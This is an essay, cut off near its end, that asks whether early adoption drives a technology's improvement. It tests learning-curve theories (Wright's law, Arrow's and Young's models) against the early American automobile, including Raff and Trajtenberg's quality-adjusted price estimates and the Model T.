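# Does early adoption drive a technology's long-run progress? The early automobile as a test case

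## The claim that use improves a technology

Many technologies are worse or more expensive than what they eventually replace when they first reach the market, then become cheap and good over the following decades. Economists, historians and engineers have argued for most of a century about how much of that improvement comes from use. The main evidence comes from the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright, who showed in 1936 that the cost of an airframe fell as the total number built rose. Economists have since found the same pattern in many products, and governments have subsidised young industries because of it. The early automobile is the usual example in popular writing.

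Deployment means that paying or ordinary users put a technology to real use, as opposed to testing it in a laboratory. Early adoption is narrower and means that people buy and use a technology while it is still worse or more expensive than what it would replace. A mine owner who buys an engine because it already pumps water at a profit is deploying the engine but is not an early adopter.

### The car and the horse

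In *The 77% threshold* (2023), a post on Seth's Blog, the American marketing writer Seth Godin writes that the first gasoline cars could not compete with horses. People had spent thousands of years arranging their lives around the horse, while roads and fuel stations were scarce and the cars unreliable. Yet Godin thinks anyone who waits "until the new thing is better than the old thing" is taking "a big risk", because competitors will meanwhile learn the new machine and build systems around it.

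Steve Blank, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur and teacher, gives a longer version in *Blind to Disruption* (2025). The first cars were loud, expensive, hard to repair and poorly suited to rural America's dirt roads. Their few buyers were mechanical enthusiasts and the rich. Of the more than 4,000 American firms then making carriages and wagons, by Blank's count only Studebaker fully switched to automobiles. "Early cars were bad," Blank writes. "But technological S-curves bend quickly." An S-curve is a path of slow early progress, then fast progress, then levelling off. By the 1910s cars were clearly better than carriages, and the price of Ford's Model T fell from $825 in 1908 to as little as $260 in the 1920s. Blank thinks today's firms are repeating the carriage makers' mistake with AI.

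Both writers are advising firms, and their advice could be sound even if early buyers did nothing to improve the car. A carriage maker who waited until 1915 lost the business because other people had improved the car, whatever caused the improvement. The danger for a firm that waits is that rivals get ahead, while the danger for the technology would be that nobody pays for the bad early versions, so that the good later ones come late or never. The popular story treats these two dangers as one. Godin also never recommends buying. He says a firm should study a technology once it is 50% as effective as the old one, and consider building a product line on it at 77%, a figure he does not derive from anything.

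Andy Jones's essay *Horses* (2025) says instead that engines in general improved steadily for two centuries while people went on working with horses, and that 90% of American horses then disappeared between 1930 and 1950. The figures that DeLong (2026) collects in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* support the long improvement. Steam engines turned about 0.5% of the heat in their fuel into work around 1750, 2% by 1800, 10% by 1850 and 20% by 1900. The improvement was not quite steady, since efficiency rose by over 30% a decade for the first hundred years and about 15% a decade for the next fifty. The number of horses also fell more slowly than Jones says. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, it was 70% below its peak in 1950 and 85% below in 1960, and in 1940 most farms still had horses or mules and no tractor.

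By Jones's account, engines improved for two hundred years before they displaced the horse. They were in use all that time, so use could have driven the improvement even though displacing the horse could not. Jason Crawford (2024) traces these uses in the newsletter Roots of Progress. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines, and it burned so much fuel that it was profitable only where energy was cheap, as at a coal mine. Factories took more than fifty years to adopt engines widely, and steamships and locomotives came about a century after Newcomen. The number of horses rose at first, because railways carried goods over long distances and left the last miles to wagons. Customers paid for engines throughout the two centuries, but most were not early adopters, since they bought engines for jobs that engines already did at a profit. The car story leaves out the possibility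 that a technology can be profitable in one niche after another, so that nobody has to buy it at a loss.

### Four claims of rising strength

"Use improves a technology" can mean at least four things.

1. Association: as the use of a technology grows, the technology gets cheaper or better.
2. Speed: use makes the improvement come sooner than it otherwise would.
3. Main cause: use accounts for most of the improvement.
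4. Destination: early use changes how good the technology eventually becomes, and not only the date at which it gets there.

People who tell the car story usually want to support the main-cause claim or the destination claim. The facts they offer (cars were bad, people bought them, and cars became good) support only an association between adoption and improvement.

Nobody seriously disputes that unit cost tends to fall as cumulative output rises. *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (Thompson 2012) calls this "one of the best-documented empirical regularities in economics". Showing it for a given product requires a long record of output and of cost, preferably measured by a quality-adjusted price, which allows for changes in the product's features. For example, a car that costs half as much as its predecessor has improved less than the price suggests if it is also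 smaller and slower.

The speed claim is much harder to test, for reasons that Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) set out in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*. Lower costs may increase sales, rather than the other way round. Ford cut the price of the Model T and millions of people bought one, so a chart of price against total sales would slope downward even if Ford had learned nothing from selling cars. Something else, such as better materials from another industry, may also have lowered the cost while sales happened to be growing. Allowing for a general trend over time usually doesn't solve the problem, because in most industries output grows by a fairly constant percentage each year, so total output rises steadily with time and statistics cannot separate their effects. A better test would be a period when output rose or fell sharply for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond and colleagues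 use American arms production in the Second World War, when military needs set demand.

To show that use is the main cause of a technology's improvement, one has to estimate how much it would have improved anyway. A firm believer in the claim would describe a loop like the one in Max Roser's *Learning curves* (Our World in Data, 2023), in which more deployment lowers the price, the lower price makes the technology worth buying for new purposes, and the new buyers lower the price again. Solar panels are the leading case. Roser concedes that most technologies do not behave this way, and gives bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as examples. Large gains made before a technology was sold would be evidence against the claim. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Funk and Magee that found significant progress in the pre-commercial period. Engineers' itemised accounts of why a cost fell are also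 relevant, since they can be used to separate changes that depended on volume from those that came out of a laboratory.

The destination claim is stronger still, and it does not follow from the main-cause claim. Suppose that use is the only thing that ever improves cars, and that people start buying them ten years late. If the same number of people eventually buy them, cars reach the same quality ten years late. For early use to change the destination, something has to stop the late starter from catching up. One possibility is lock-in, where an early lead makes a design hard to displace, even by one that could have become better. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2017) summarises the economist Brian Arthur's version: chance favours the worse of two designs early on, the experience gained with it attracts the next buyer, and its lead may grow until switching is no longer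 worthwhile. Another possibility is that nobody goes first and the technology never comes into use. Evidence for either has to come from rival designs, ideally one that lost its early customers and later got a second chance. Such evidence is scarce because we cannot observe how an abandoned technology would have developed.

### How use could help

Use could improve a technology through several channels, and they differ in how much they need *early* use.

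Learning by doing is improvement that producers make because they have produced more. Workers get quicker, managers rearrange the line, and engineers find out which steps cause waste. This improvement builds up with experience, which here means the total number of units ever produced (also called cumulative production).

Learning by using is improvement that comes from what users discover when they operate a product. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg named the idea in *Learning by using* (1983), a chapter mostly about minor improvements, which determine how much productivity growth a major invention delivers. His best-known figure is that after a decade in service, a jet engine's maintenance cost may have fallen to 30% of its initial level.

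*How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) examines how such learning happens by following two new machines that a computer manufacturer had built for its own factories, one to inspect dots of solder on circuit boards and one to place components on them. Users reported 27 problems serious enough to merit repair, 22 of which surprised both users and developers. For example, the placing machine's camera had worked perfectly in the laboratory on green sample boards, but the factory also used light yellow boards, against which the camera could not detect the metal patterns. The factory staff did not know that colour would matter, and the developers did not think to ask.

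A sufficiently faithful simulation would in principle have exposed 15 of the 22 surprises, though it would have been costly, because the relevant information already existed when the developers were designing the machine. The other seven arose from changes that people made after installation, often because users had realized they wanted something different, and earlier tests were unlikely to catch those. This is good evidence that developers learn things from real use that they miss in the laboratory, though it comes from two machines in a single company. It is weaker evidence that progress requires mass adoption, because most of the mismatches that existed from the start came to light within a month of installation, in a handful of factories. This suggests that a technology needs some real users in varied conditions, but may not need very many.

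Economies of scale are lower unit costs that come from making more at one time. A large press that stamps out car bodies is cheap per body only if it runs all day. Because these savings depend on current rather than past output, a firm that skipped the early years could in principle build the large plant later and get the same savings.

Sales also bring in revenue that can pay for research, and the prospect of further sales makes research worth doing. An improvement that saves a dollar per unit is worth a thousand dollars to a firm that will make a thousand units and a million to one that will make a million. Lafond and colleagues describe a study of chemical products by Sinclair and colleagues in which cost followed production experience most closely where the firm had run research projects on that product. But investors, governments or a parent company's older business can also fund research,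 and to that extent it does not depend on early customers.

Use also leads to spending on complements, the other things a technology needs to be useful. For the car, these were roads, fuel stations, driver licensing and traffic laws. A paved road makes a car far more useful without changing the car itself, so records of manufacturing costs don't include this effect.

Unlike all of these, exogenous progress is improvement that would have come without more production of the product, for example from science or other industries. Whether an improvement is exogenous depends on which product is being considered. Blank points out that early cars took their leaf springs, axles and wood-framed bodies from carriages. Those parts were exogenous to the car, though they came from generations of carriage building.

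### Wright's law and Moore's law

Two simple formulas stand for the two sides of the argument. Wright's law is the rule that unit cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of experience:

c = c0 × Z^(-b)

Here c is the cost of a unit, Z is experience, c0 is the cost of the first unit, and b is a constant that differs between technologies. Doubling Z multiplies the cost by 2^(-b), whatever the starting value of Z. The learning rate is the percentage fall in cost from each doubling, 1 - 2^(-b).

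At a learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.32. A unit that costs 100 today will cost 80 when experience has doubled, 64 after a second doubling and about 51 after a third, when producers have made eight times as many units as they had at the start. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026), a study of rocket launches, found that each 1% increase in the total payload sent to space went with a 0.34% fall in the cost per kilogram (b = 0.34), or about 21% per doubling. Way and colleagues report that the great majority of published learning rates lie between 5% and 40%. Most minerals and fossil fuels have a rate near zero.

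The formula explains why advocates of the argument emphasize early use. At a 20% learning rate, making a thousand more units cuts the unit cost by a fifth if producers have already made a thousand, but by only about 0.03% if they have made a million.

Wright's law describes how a technology's cost falls as cumulative production grows, but it does not identify the cause. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) lays out the usual reasoning that cumulative production measures experience, that firms use experience to improve the technology, and that the improvements lower its cost. Any of these steps could fail in a particular industry even if costs still followed the curve Wright described. Thompson notes that Wright was careful not to call the result a learning curve. Only one of Wright's three proposed explanations is unambiguously learning, and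 the other two fit economies of scale just as well. Later users were less careful. In 1968 the Boston Consulting Group told its clients that costs fell by 20 to 30% with each doubling of cumulative production and would go on falling "without limit".

Moore's law began as an observation about the number of transistors on a chip. In its general form it is the rule that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each year, whatever is produced:

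c = c0 × (1 - r)^t

Moore's law, applied to technologies in general, puts cost after t years at c0(1 − r)^t, where c0 is the starting cost and r is the yearly fall. With r at 10%, a cost of 100 becomes 90 after one year and about 73 after three, whether producers have made ten units or ten million. If this rule described the causes of progress, a buyer who waited ten years would lose ten years' use of the technology but wouldn't slow its progress. Under Wright's law, read causally, the same buyer would slow progress a little for everyone. But the two laws predict the same fall in cost whenever total output grows by a steady percentage each year. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) examined 62 technologies, and output grew roughly this way in nearly all of them.

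## Economic models of learning from production and use

Economists can rarely tell from cost records alone whether production caused an improvement, so they have also built models that assume how people learn and calculate how progress changes when people produce more, or sooner.

### Learning through investment

Growth theorists of the 1950s could not explain two centuries of rising output by the growing stock of machines alone. As Geanakoplos explains in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, Robert Solow and others filled the gap by assuming that technology improves with the passage of time, as under Moore's law. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962) that trend projections are "basically a confession of ignorance" and not something a government can change.

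Arrow wanted a model in which progress depends on what people do. Wright had found that the number of hours needed to build the Nth airframe was proportional to N^(-1/3), a learning rate of about 21%. At the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, output per worker-hour had risen by close to 2% a year for 15 years without new investment. Arrow also read the psychologists, and concluded that people learn by solving new problems and not by repeating old ones. He therefore measured experience by accumulated investment, because he reasoned that each new machine changes the conditions of work and gives workers new problems to solve. This measure fits Horndal rather badly, since the workers there kept improving while using the old machines.

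In Arrow's own version every machine has a serial number, and a machine with a higher number needs less labour. Levhari (1971), in *Extensions of Arrow's "Learning by Doing"*, showed that most of the results hold for a much wider class of production functions, so little is lost by using the simpler form that Groth (2016) gives in *Perspectives on learning by doing and learning by investing*. If K is the stock of machines built up so far and A is the productivity of labour, then

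A = K^λ

where λ (lambda) is the strength of learning. With λ at 1/3, doubling the stock of machines raises A by 26%. If investment stops, K stops growing and so does A, however long people go on producing with the machines they have.

Steady investment is not enough to keep growth going either. Suppose output is Y = K^(1/3) × (A × L)^(2/3), where L is the number of workers. Replacing A with K^(1/3) gives Y = K^(5/9) × L^(2/3). Doubling the machines now raises output by 47%, compared with 26% if workers learned nothing. But a society that invests a fixed share of its output can then buy only 47% more new machines a year, and it would need twice as many to keep the stock growing at the same percentage rate. With a fixed workforce, growth fades towards zero. HET Website's *Endogenous Growth Theory* shows that this happens whenever the exponent on capital, with learning included, is below one.

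Growth continues only if the workforce grows, say at a rate n. In steady growth, machines and output increase at the same rate g. Output growth is the sum of workforce growth, n, and productivity growth, λg, so g = n + λg, or g = n/(1 - λ). Output per worker then grows at λn/(1 - λ). If λ is 1/3 and the workforce grows by 1% a year, output per worker grows by 0.5% a year.

The share of output that people invest does not appear in this formula. Groth points out that policy can raise growth for a time, and so raise the level of output, without changing the long-run growth rate. A country that permanently invests more ends up richer than it would have been. A country that invests heavily for ten years and then returns to its old investment rate gets ahead for a while, but its larger stock of machines yields proportionately less output, so the stock grows more slowly until the country is back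 near the path it would have followed anyway. In Arrow's model, then, a burst of early purchases brings progress forward but does not change the long-run path.

If λ instead equals one, output is proportional to the stock of machines, and a country with a 10% head start keeps it for ever. Romer (1986), in *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth*, went further and assumed increasing returns to knowledge, so that people's reactions can amplify a small early disturbance. He also questioned, on empirical grounds, the implication of Arrow's model that growth per head rises with population growth and disappears without it.

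The strength of learning therefore matters a great deal. Groth reports a λ of about 1/3 for airframes and between 0.17 and 0.35 for wartime shipyards. Doubling the shipyard figure, as a generous allowance for what firms learn from one another, gives at most about 2/3. He admits this is a rough guess, but it is well short of one. Romer later moved away from the view that investment drives growth. If capital accumulation drove technology, a faster-growing workforce should raise productivity growth by encouraging investment, but the observed correlation between workforce growth and productivity growth is negative. Romer (1990) concluded that long-run growth must depend on something that does not vary one for one with investment in physical capital.

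### Why learning in one product runs out

Learning in Arrow's model slows down but never reaches a limit. Young (1993), in *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing*, argues that this cannot be right, since people have always produced things, yet technology barely advanced for most of history. For millennia, Europeans used a throat-and-girth harness that partly choked their horses, until the invading Avars brought the trace harness in the sixth century. Chinese technology stagnated for some 600 years from the mid-thirteenth century, while the population, and presumably its total experience of production, grew enormously.

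Young also disputes the opposite assumption, common in theories of invention, that a new technology is at least as good as the old one from the start. Steamships dominated short routes by 1850, but on long voyages they were slower, less reliable and more expensive to run than sailing ships, and they did not dominate all routes until the mid-1880s.

His model arranges all goods along a line in order of sophistication. Each good has a floor, a minimum number of labour hours that producers can reach with practice, and more advanced goods have lower floors. N is the newest good anyone has invented. T is the most advanced good whose floor producers have already reached. The labour needed for good s is

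a × e^(-s) for a good that is no more advanced than T

a × e^(s - 2T) for a good between T and N

where a is a constant. T moves forward in proportion to the labour that people spend making goods between T and N. Making a mature good teaches nothing further. N moves forward in proportion to the labour that firms put into research.

A numerical example shows how progress stalls if it depends on production alone. Let a be 100 hours, T be 0 and N be 1. Good 0 is mature and takes 100 hours to make. Good 1 is new and takes 272 hours, but learning can reduce this to 37. Suppose that 1,000 worker-years spent on goods that are not yet mature move T from 0 to 1. Good 1 takes 100 hours after the first 500 worker-years and 37 after all 1,000. Another million worker-years would leave it at 37, whereas under Wright's law with a 20% learning rate, a thousandfold rise in experience should cut the hours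 by nearly 90%. Progress resumes only if somebody invents good 2, which would take 100 hours at first and could eventually take 14.

Consumers in Young's model buy good 1 at 272 hours of labour, even though good 0 takes only 100, because they like variety and will pay extra for it. With the preferences he assumes, they will pay up to roughly five times the labour of the best mature product. Goods above that limit find no buyers and remain unbuilt, like the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s, which needed more precise engineering than the craftsmen of the day could manage.

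Invention depends on learning in turn, because a patent earns little until practice has made the product cheap. The factor that limits growth depends on the size of the market. In an economy with L workers and an interest rate of ρ (rho), nobody invents anything if a new good takes at least L/ρ worker-years to invent. With 1,000 workers and a 5% interest rate, that threshold is 20,000 worker-years. Without invention, how fast people learn makes no difference, because they have nothing new to practise on.

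In a very large market invention is so profitable that designs pile up ahead of experience, and firms hold patents on goods they cannot yet sell. Half of all production workers are then making unfinished goods. If ψ (psi) is the rate at which each of them learns, the growth rate is

g = ψL / (2 + ψa_R)

In this case, growth depends on what people choose to buy and make, not on the interest rate. A subsidy to inventors would also leave growth unchanged, because it would only add to the designs waiting to be produced. In markets between these extremes, both research and production affect growth.

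In Young's model, early use speeds progress when good designs exist and producers need more experience with them, but it has no effect when there is no new design to work on. Young also assumes that learning spreads equally to all goods. Clockmakers' skill with gears helped build early British industrial machinery, and casting church bells taught craftsmen to make better cannon. Where such spillovers are strong, a product may improve because people bought something else.

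The limit on learning is an assumption, but *Learning by Doing* (Thompson, 2010), a review of the empirical literature, found support for it. Productivity growth always levelled off where learning was mainly a passive by-product of production, and where productivity kept growing, other factors generally contributed too. The limit depends partly on how learning is defined. Young considers a firm that makes a nearly worthless first product and learns from making it how to make a good one. If the firm can keep that knowledge to itself, Young says, its spending could equally be called learning by doing or research. On this view, a carmaker that sells bad cars to learn how to build better ones is investing in research, and the limit on passive learning does not apply to it.

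Experience can also hold progress back. In *The Bayesian Foundations of Learning by Doing*, Boyan Jovanovic and Yaw Nyarko model a person who loses some skill with every change of technology, and more when the change is bigger. Someone highly skilled in the old technology may sensibly never switch, and so never grow, while a less skilled person keeps switching and eventually overtakes them.

### Trial and error in a complicated design

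None of this explains why unit cost should follow Wright's curve, or why some products improve faster than others. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, derive both from a simple model of engineering. A product has several components, each with its own cost. At each step, an engineer changes one randomly chosen component, which alters its cost and the costs of the components that depend on it. The engineer keeps the change only if it lowers the combined cost of the affected components.

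Suppose the cost of one component lies between 0 and 1, and each new attempt is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. An attempt succeeds if it lowers the cost, so half of attempts succeed when the cost is 0.5 and one in a hundred when it is 0.01. Because each success halves the cost on average but successes become rarer as the cost falls, the cost falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of attempts.

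Dependence between components makes success much rarer. When a lone component costs 0.1, one attempt in ten improves it. If three components each cost 0.1 and every change alters all three, only about one attempt in 220 lowers their total. In general, cost falls in proportion to

t^(-1/(γd))

where d is the number of components that each change affects and γ (gamma) is the difficulty of improving a single component. With γ equal to 1, doubling the number of attempts cuts the cost by 50% when d is 1, by 21% when d is 3 and by 7% when d is 10. Halving the cost takes twice as many attempts when d is 1, eight times as many when d is 3, and over a thousand times as many when d is 10. The total number of components does not affect this long-run rate.

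In real designs, some components have many more connections than others. A component that engineers can't change without also changing many others becomes a bottleneck, and in the long run the worst bottleneck determines how fast the whole product improves. When McNerney and colleagues simulated a seven-component design with one bad bottleneck, its cost fell in irregular steps with long waits between them. With several equally bad bottlenecks, the cost fell more smoothly. The researchers suggest that designers could speed progress by reducing the connections between components.

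In this model, early use affects progress only through the number of attempts at improvement, and the model does not specify what causes an attempt. If each unit produced gives engineers one more chance to try something, the result is Wright's law. If a laboratory doubles its attempts every few years regardless of sales, the result is Moore's law. McNerney and colleagues note that researchers seriously dispute whether production, research spending or time is the best proxy for effort. The engineers in the model also try changes at random and remember nothing, whereas real engineers know some science and build on earlier designs. McNerney and colleagues propose comparing how the components of real designs depend on one another with the cost histories of those designs. They do not carry out this test, which would be difficult because nobody can measure γ separately.

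### What only operation reveals

Rosenberg's case for learning by using was that when a machine's parts interact in ways engineers cannot calculate, some of the interactions appear only in service. He thought such learning mattered most for complicated, long-lived equipment, and his main example was aircraft. Manufacturers used some of what airlines learned to change their designs, and Rosenberg called this kind of learning embodied knowledge. For example, once flying had shown how much an aircraft could carry, and engines had improved, manufacturers lengthened the fuselage of existing models such as the Douglas DC-8 and added seats.

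Other lessons changed only how people treated the machine, and Rosenberg called these disembodied. Airlines at first overhauled a new type of jet engine often, as a precaution, and then lengthened the intervals as it proved reliable. Maintenance costs could fall steeply without any change to the engine.

This sort of knowledge takes time to collect. Running one engine for ten thousand hours takes more than a year even without stopping, and building more engines does not shorten that. A manufacturer that starts ten years late therefore cannot catch up at once, even with plenty of money. But a few heavily flown aircraft reveal wear about as well as a large fleet does, so this is a stronger argument for early use than for mass adoption.

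### Do markets steer invention?

Sales might also matter before any learning takes place, because the prospect of sales attracts inventors. The economist Jacob Schmookler made this case in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966). He sorted patents by the industry that would use the invention and compared their number with that industry's investment. Railroad patenting tended to rise and fall with investment but to turn slightly later, which suggests that investment was leading. Industries that bought more equipment also attracted more patents for it, roughly in proportion. Horseshoe patents declined once engines began to replace horses. However, patent counts measure inventors' effort and are a poor measure of how far a technology improved.

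By the 1970s many policy studies took it as settled that demand "pulls" innovation. *The Influence of Market Demand upon Innovation* (David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg, 1979) re-examined the evidence and found that it did not support the claim. Many of the studies had confused demand with need, but people need many things that nobody invents. Economists use "demand" to mean what buyers will pay for at a given price. To show that demand caused an invention, a study has to show that demand increased beforehand. Otherwise the invention may have come from a technical advance, which lowered the price and so raised sales.

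The way researchers classified their cases added to the problem. Sumner Myers and Donald Marquis had surveyed 567 innovations, and readers took about three-quarters of them to be responses to demand. That figure included innovations that began with a firm's wish to improve its own production, which every firm always has. Samples of successful innovations are also biased, since a successful product must have met some demand. Mowery and Rosenberg accepted that demand matters, but objected that the studies had not shown it to matter more than what science and engineering made possible. They argued that invention needs both. Young's threshold also combines the two, since whether anyone invents depends on the size of the market and the cost of the invention.

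### When early use should matter

In these models, early use speeds progress when producers still have something to learn about the design, they learn it from making or operating the product, and no laboratory would have found it as soon. The effect should be greatest where promising designs already exist but are too expensive or unreliable to sell widely. It should be smaller for products with many interdependent parts, because each additional attempt to improve them is less likely to succeed.

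Raising the long-run level is harder. With learning of ordinary strength, the effect of an early burst of investment fades in Arrow's model, and in Young's model each product reaches the same floor whenever people start making it. Early use has a lasting effect if it leads to lock-in or if learning is about as strong as Romer's 1986 theory requires. It could also matter if chance plays a large part. Solow's *Learning from 'Learning by Doing'* combines Arrow's gradual learning with separate innovations that arrive at random, and in that model early good luck can have a persistent effect.

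Expected sales can also change where a technology ends up, by persuading someone to pay for an invention that would otherwise never happen. That decision depends on the profit investors foresee. If they are confident of a large market in twenty years, they may pay for the work even with no early adopters, although early sales might be what convinces them. In Jovanovic and Nyarko's model, early use can instead hold back progress, because long practice with the first version can leave people too skilled in it to move to the next.

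Early use should not affect the speed of a technology's progress or the level it eventually reaches in three cases: when producers have already reduced the product's cost to its floor, when further progress requires an invention that more production would not lead to, and when progress is exogenous. Subsidising purchases in these cases produces more units of the same product, which may still be worth having for their own sake.

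## How the car improved from 1900 to 1940

The early car industry looks like a good place for the kind of learning these models describe. Makers had many competing designs, nobody could calculate how all the parts of a car would behave together, and American output grew from 2,500 vehicles in 1899 to about 3.75 million in 1923, according to *The Road to the Model T* (Wells, 2007).

### The first buyers

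American car buyers in 1900 could choose steam, electric or gasoline power. Gasoline cars were noisy, smelly and hard to start, and they shook violently and stalled easily. Most vehicles suited only one use. A roomy carriage that was good for driving to the theatre did badly on an unpaved country road, and engineers did not yet know how to build one car for both.

Before 1899 the Cleveland carmaker Alexander Winton sold almost entirely to engineers who wanted to experiment with a working automobile, as Flink reports in *The Car Culture* from Winton's records. Winton then drove from Cleveland to New York with a newspaper reporter, and the publicity attracted buyers from the general public. The first buyers of several makes were mainly businessmen, though physicians and engineers also bought many. Doctors drove their horses hard on house calls, and they invariably reported that a car was cheaper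 and more reliable. The car was already better than a horse for that job, so these doctors were not early adopters in the strict sense.

Most other owners drove too little to save any money. They bought cars for pleasure, to race or to tour country roads where the alternatives were a horse, a bicycle or walking. *The Model T* (Eli, Hausman and Rhode, 2025) compares the car of 1909 to a yacht today. There was about one car for every 300 Americans, and only 790 in Arkansas. More than half the cars sold in 1908 cost over $1,375, when a factory worker earned about $518 a year.

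Early car makers had more customers than they could serve, contrary to the popular story that the car depended on a few people willing to put up with a bad product. Flink writes that demand far exceeded supply by 1907, even though buyers paid cash on delivery and got no warranty. The number of cars starting the Glidden Tour, an annual reliability run, fell from 49 in 1907 to 13 in 1909. A tour official explained that makers already had more orders than they could fill and did not need the advertising. The average price of cars from one association of makers rose from $1,170 in 1903 to $1,784 in 1905. Flink thinks makers could have lowered prices sooner but saw no reason to while rich buyers took every car. If he is right, part of the later fall in prices came from lower profit per car, and prices are a poor guide to costs in these years.

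These motorists did help to change the design. European makers built cars close to the ground so that they could corner fast on smooth roads. American country roads were often two deep ruts with a stony ridge between them, which scraped the underside of a low car. American makers therefore raised the chassis, strengthened the axles and frame, and fitted larger engines that could pull a car out of mud. This is learning by using, and a small number of well-off drivers was enough to produce it. Makers also learned a good deal on their own. In 1901 the Olds company had its tester Roy Chapin drive one of its light cars 820 miles from Detroit to New York over very muddy roads. Flink regards races as useful mainly for exposing weak points in a design.

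### Measuring the improvement

*Quality-Adjusted Prices for the American Automobile Industry* (Raff and Trajtenberg, 1996) estimates how fast cars improved. It uses more than 11,000 entries of prices and specifications, copied from tables that trade magazines printed at the time of the New York Auto Show, for every second year from 1906 to 1940. Each entry pairs a mechanical design with one body style, so a chassis that a firm sold as both an open car and a closed car counts as two entries.

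The average price of a car fell from $3,290 in 1906 to $1,611 in 1940, a drop of 51%. Consumer prices rose by 59% over those years, so after inflation the average car became almost 70% cheaper. In 1906, every new car on the market cost more than the country's yearly output per person, which was $336. By 1940, output per person was $754, and 59 models cost that much or less.

The car of 1940 was also a different machine. To compare like with like, Raff and Trajtenberg used a hedonic regression, a statistical method that estimates how much of a product's price goes with each of its features. They took each pair of neighbouring survey years and fitted an equation of this form:

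ln(price) = constant + b1 × wheelbase + b2 × engine size + (terms for mechanical systems) + a × D

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles, represents the car's size. The mechanical systems are the rear axle, clutch, brakes, drive and springs, in the years when the tables gave usable details. D is 0 for cars from the earlier year and 1 for cars from the later year, so a measures the change in price between the two years for cars with the same listed features. The percentage change is e^a - 1. For 1906 and 1908, a was -0.36, so a car with given features cost 30% less in 1908. Each extra inch of wheelbase was associated with a price about 4% higher.

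Linking the pairs of years gives a quality-adjusted price for the whole period. The table shows selected years in 1993 dollars.

| Year | Average price | Quality-adjusted price |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 | $52,640 | $52,640 |
| 1910 | $39,860 | $27,583 |
| 1914 | $44,242 | $20,424 |
| 1918 | $24,875 | $12,160 |
| 1922 | $27,146 | $13,634 |
| 1930 | $20,702 | $7,896 |
| 1940 | $16,565 | $8,107 |

The quality-adjusted price of cars fell by slightly more than 5% a year on average, halving about every thirteen years. It fell much faster at the start, by about 11% a year from 1906 to 1918, which was roughly half the rate for personal computers in the 1980s. The price in 1940 was no lower than in 1930. Raff and Trajtenberg combined their figures with the economist Robert Gordon's for the decades after the Second World War and found that most of the decline between 1906 and 1983 came before the 1920s.

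Wright's law and Young's model of bounded learning would both predict such a slowdown as total output grew. The figures fit less well with the idea that mass production started the improvement. By 1912, the year before Ford began to install moving assembly lines, the quality-adjusted price had already fallen by 54%. Measured quality rose fastest between 1906 and 1914, then hardly at all for ten years. Raff and Trajtenberg point out that in those early years more of the people running car firms were engineers or mechanics, and ideas passed freely between firms. However, the steepest price falls are based on the least data, as the survey covered 153 entries for 1908 and 1,006 for 1910.

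Of the 5% yearly fall, about 3% came from lower inflation-adjusted prices and the remaining 2% from better cars. If one credits lower prices to cheaper manufacture and higher quality to better design, manufacture accounts for 60% of the improvement and design for 40%. Raff and Trajtenberg advise caution about this split. Engineers often make a product cheaper to build by simplifying its design, and the split would count that gain as manufacture. Prices also fall when competition cuts into profits or when materials become cheaper.

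The researchers also had no sales figures for individual models, so a car that sold a few dozen copies counted as much as the Model T. The average price fell by almost half, after inflation, between 1914 and 1918, just after Ford introduced mass production. Raff and Trajtenberg warn against crediting Ford for this, because at first nobody else used the new methods, and Ford sold so few different models that its cars made up a tiny part of the sample. Other makers may have cut prices to compete with Ford or found new kinds of customer, and wartime buyers may have preferred smaller cars. From 1922 to 1924, a separate price index for the cheapest Ford was less than half the general index, so progress in the cars that most people bought was well ahead of the average. The two indexes came back together by 1930.

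The method also relies on features that magazines listed, so it captures comfort, safety and reliability only to the extent that they correlate with size, power or clutch type. It counts a smaller car as worse, even if its low price lets a family own a car for the first time.

### The Model T's price curve

Ford introduced the Model T in October 1908. It seated five, weighed 1,200 pounds and had a 20-horsepower engine, or 60 pounds per horsepower. Wells puts the usual figure for good cars at about 80 pounds. The much-praised Thomas Flyer had 64, but it cost $3,500, while the Model T cost $850. Many simpler cars were cheaper, including Ford's two-seat Model N at $600.

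The Model T's price rose to $950 before Ford began cutting it yearly. The touring version cost $780 from October 1910 and $600 in 1912. Its price fell to $360 in 1916 (Potter 2025, *How Ford built “an efficiency engine” around the Model T*) and $298 in 1923. Eli and colleagues put production at 10,660 in the first year, 170,211 in 1913, over 900,000 in 1920 and over 2 million in 1923.

Business writers later treated the Model T as a textbook example of the experience curve. Michel Baudin (2011) recalls on his blog a chart by Bruce Henderson, founder of the Boston Consulting Group, in which the car's price fell along a straight line from 1908 to 1927 when plotted against total output on logarithmic scales. Such a line means that the price fell by the same percentage each time total output doubled. After inflation, the price roughly halved between 1909 and 1915 and halved again by 1921, while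 Ford's total output of the car doubled about nine times, from 10,660 to more than five million. Each doubling therefore left the price at about 86% of its previous level (2^(-2/9)), which implies a learning rate of about 14% if price is a fair stand-in for cost.

O'Reilly's *Better, Simpler Strategy*, a business book, attributes the whole fall in Ford's cost per car to "learning alone". It puts that cost at $1,300 in 1909 and $840 in 1926, by which time Ford had built 10 million cars. Ford was selling the car for $850 in 1909, so the $1,300 can hardly be in 1909 dollars. In any case, the figures imply a learning rate of only about 4%.

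Low prices also raise sales, as Lafond and colleagues point out, so a smooth learning curve would not prove that learning lowered the cost. Raff and Trajtenberg observe that the mass market appeared only when the price fell to about $500, a sixth of what the average car had cost.

### Experience, scale, machinery and engineering

Before April 1913, one Ford worker at a bench took about 20 minutes to assemble a flywheel magneto, which supplied the spark for the engine. Ford then lined the workers up along a frame, and each did one small step and slid the work to the next person. The assembly time fell to just over 13 minutes. Within a year it fell to five, as engineers raised the line so that nobody had to bend and used a chain to keep the work moving at a steady pace.

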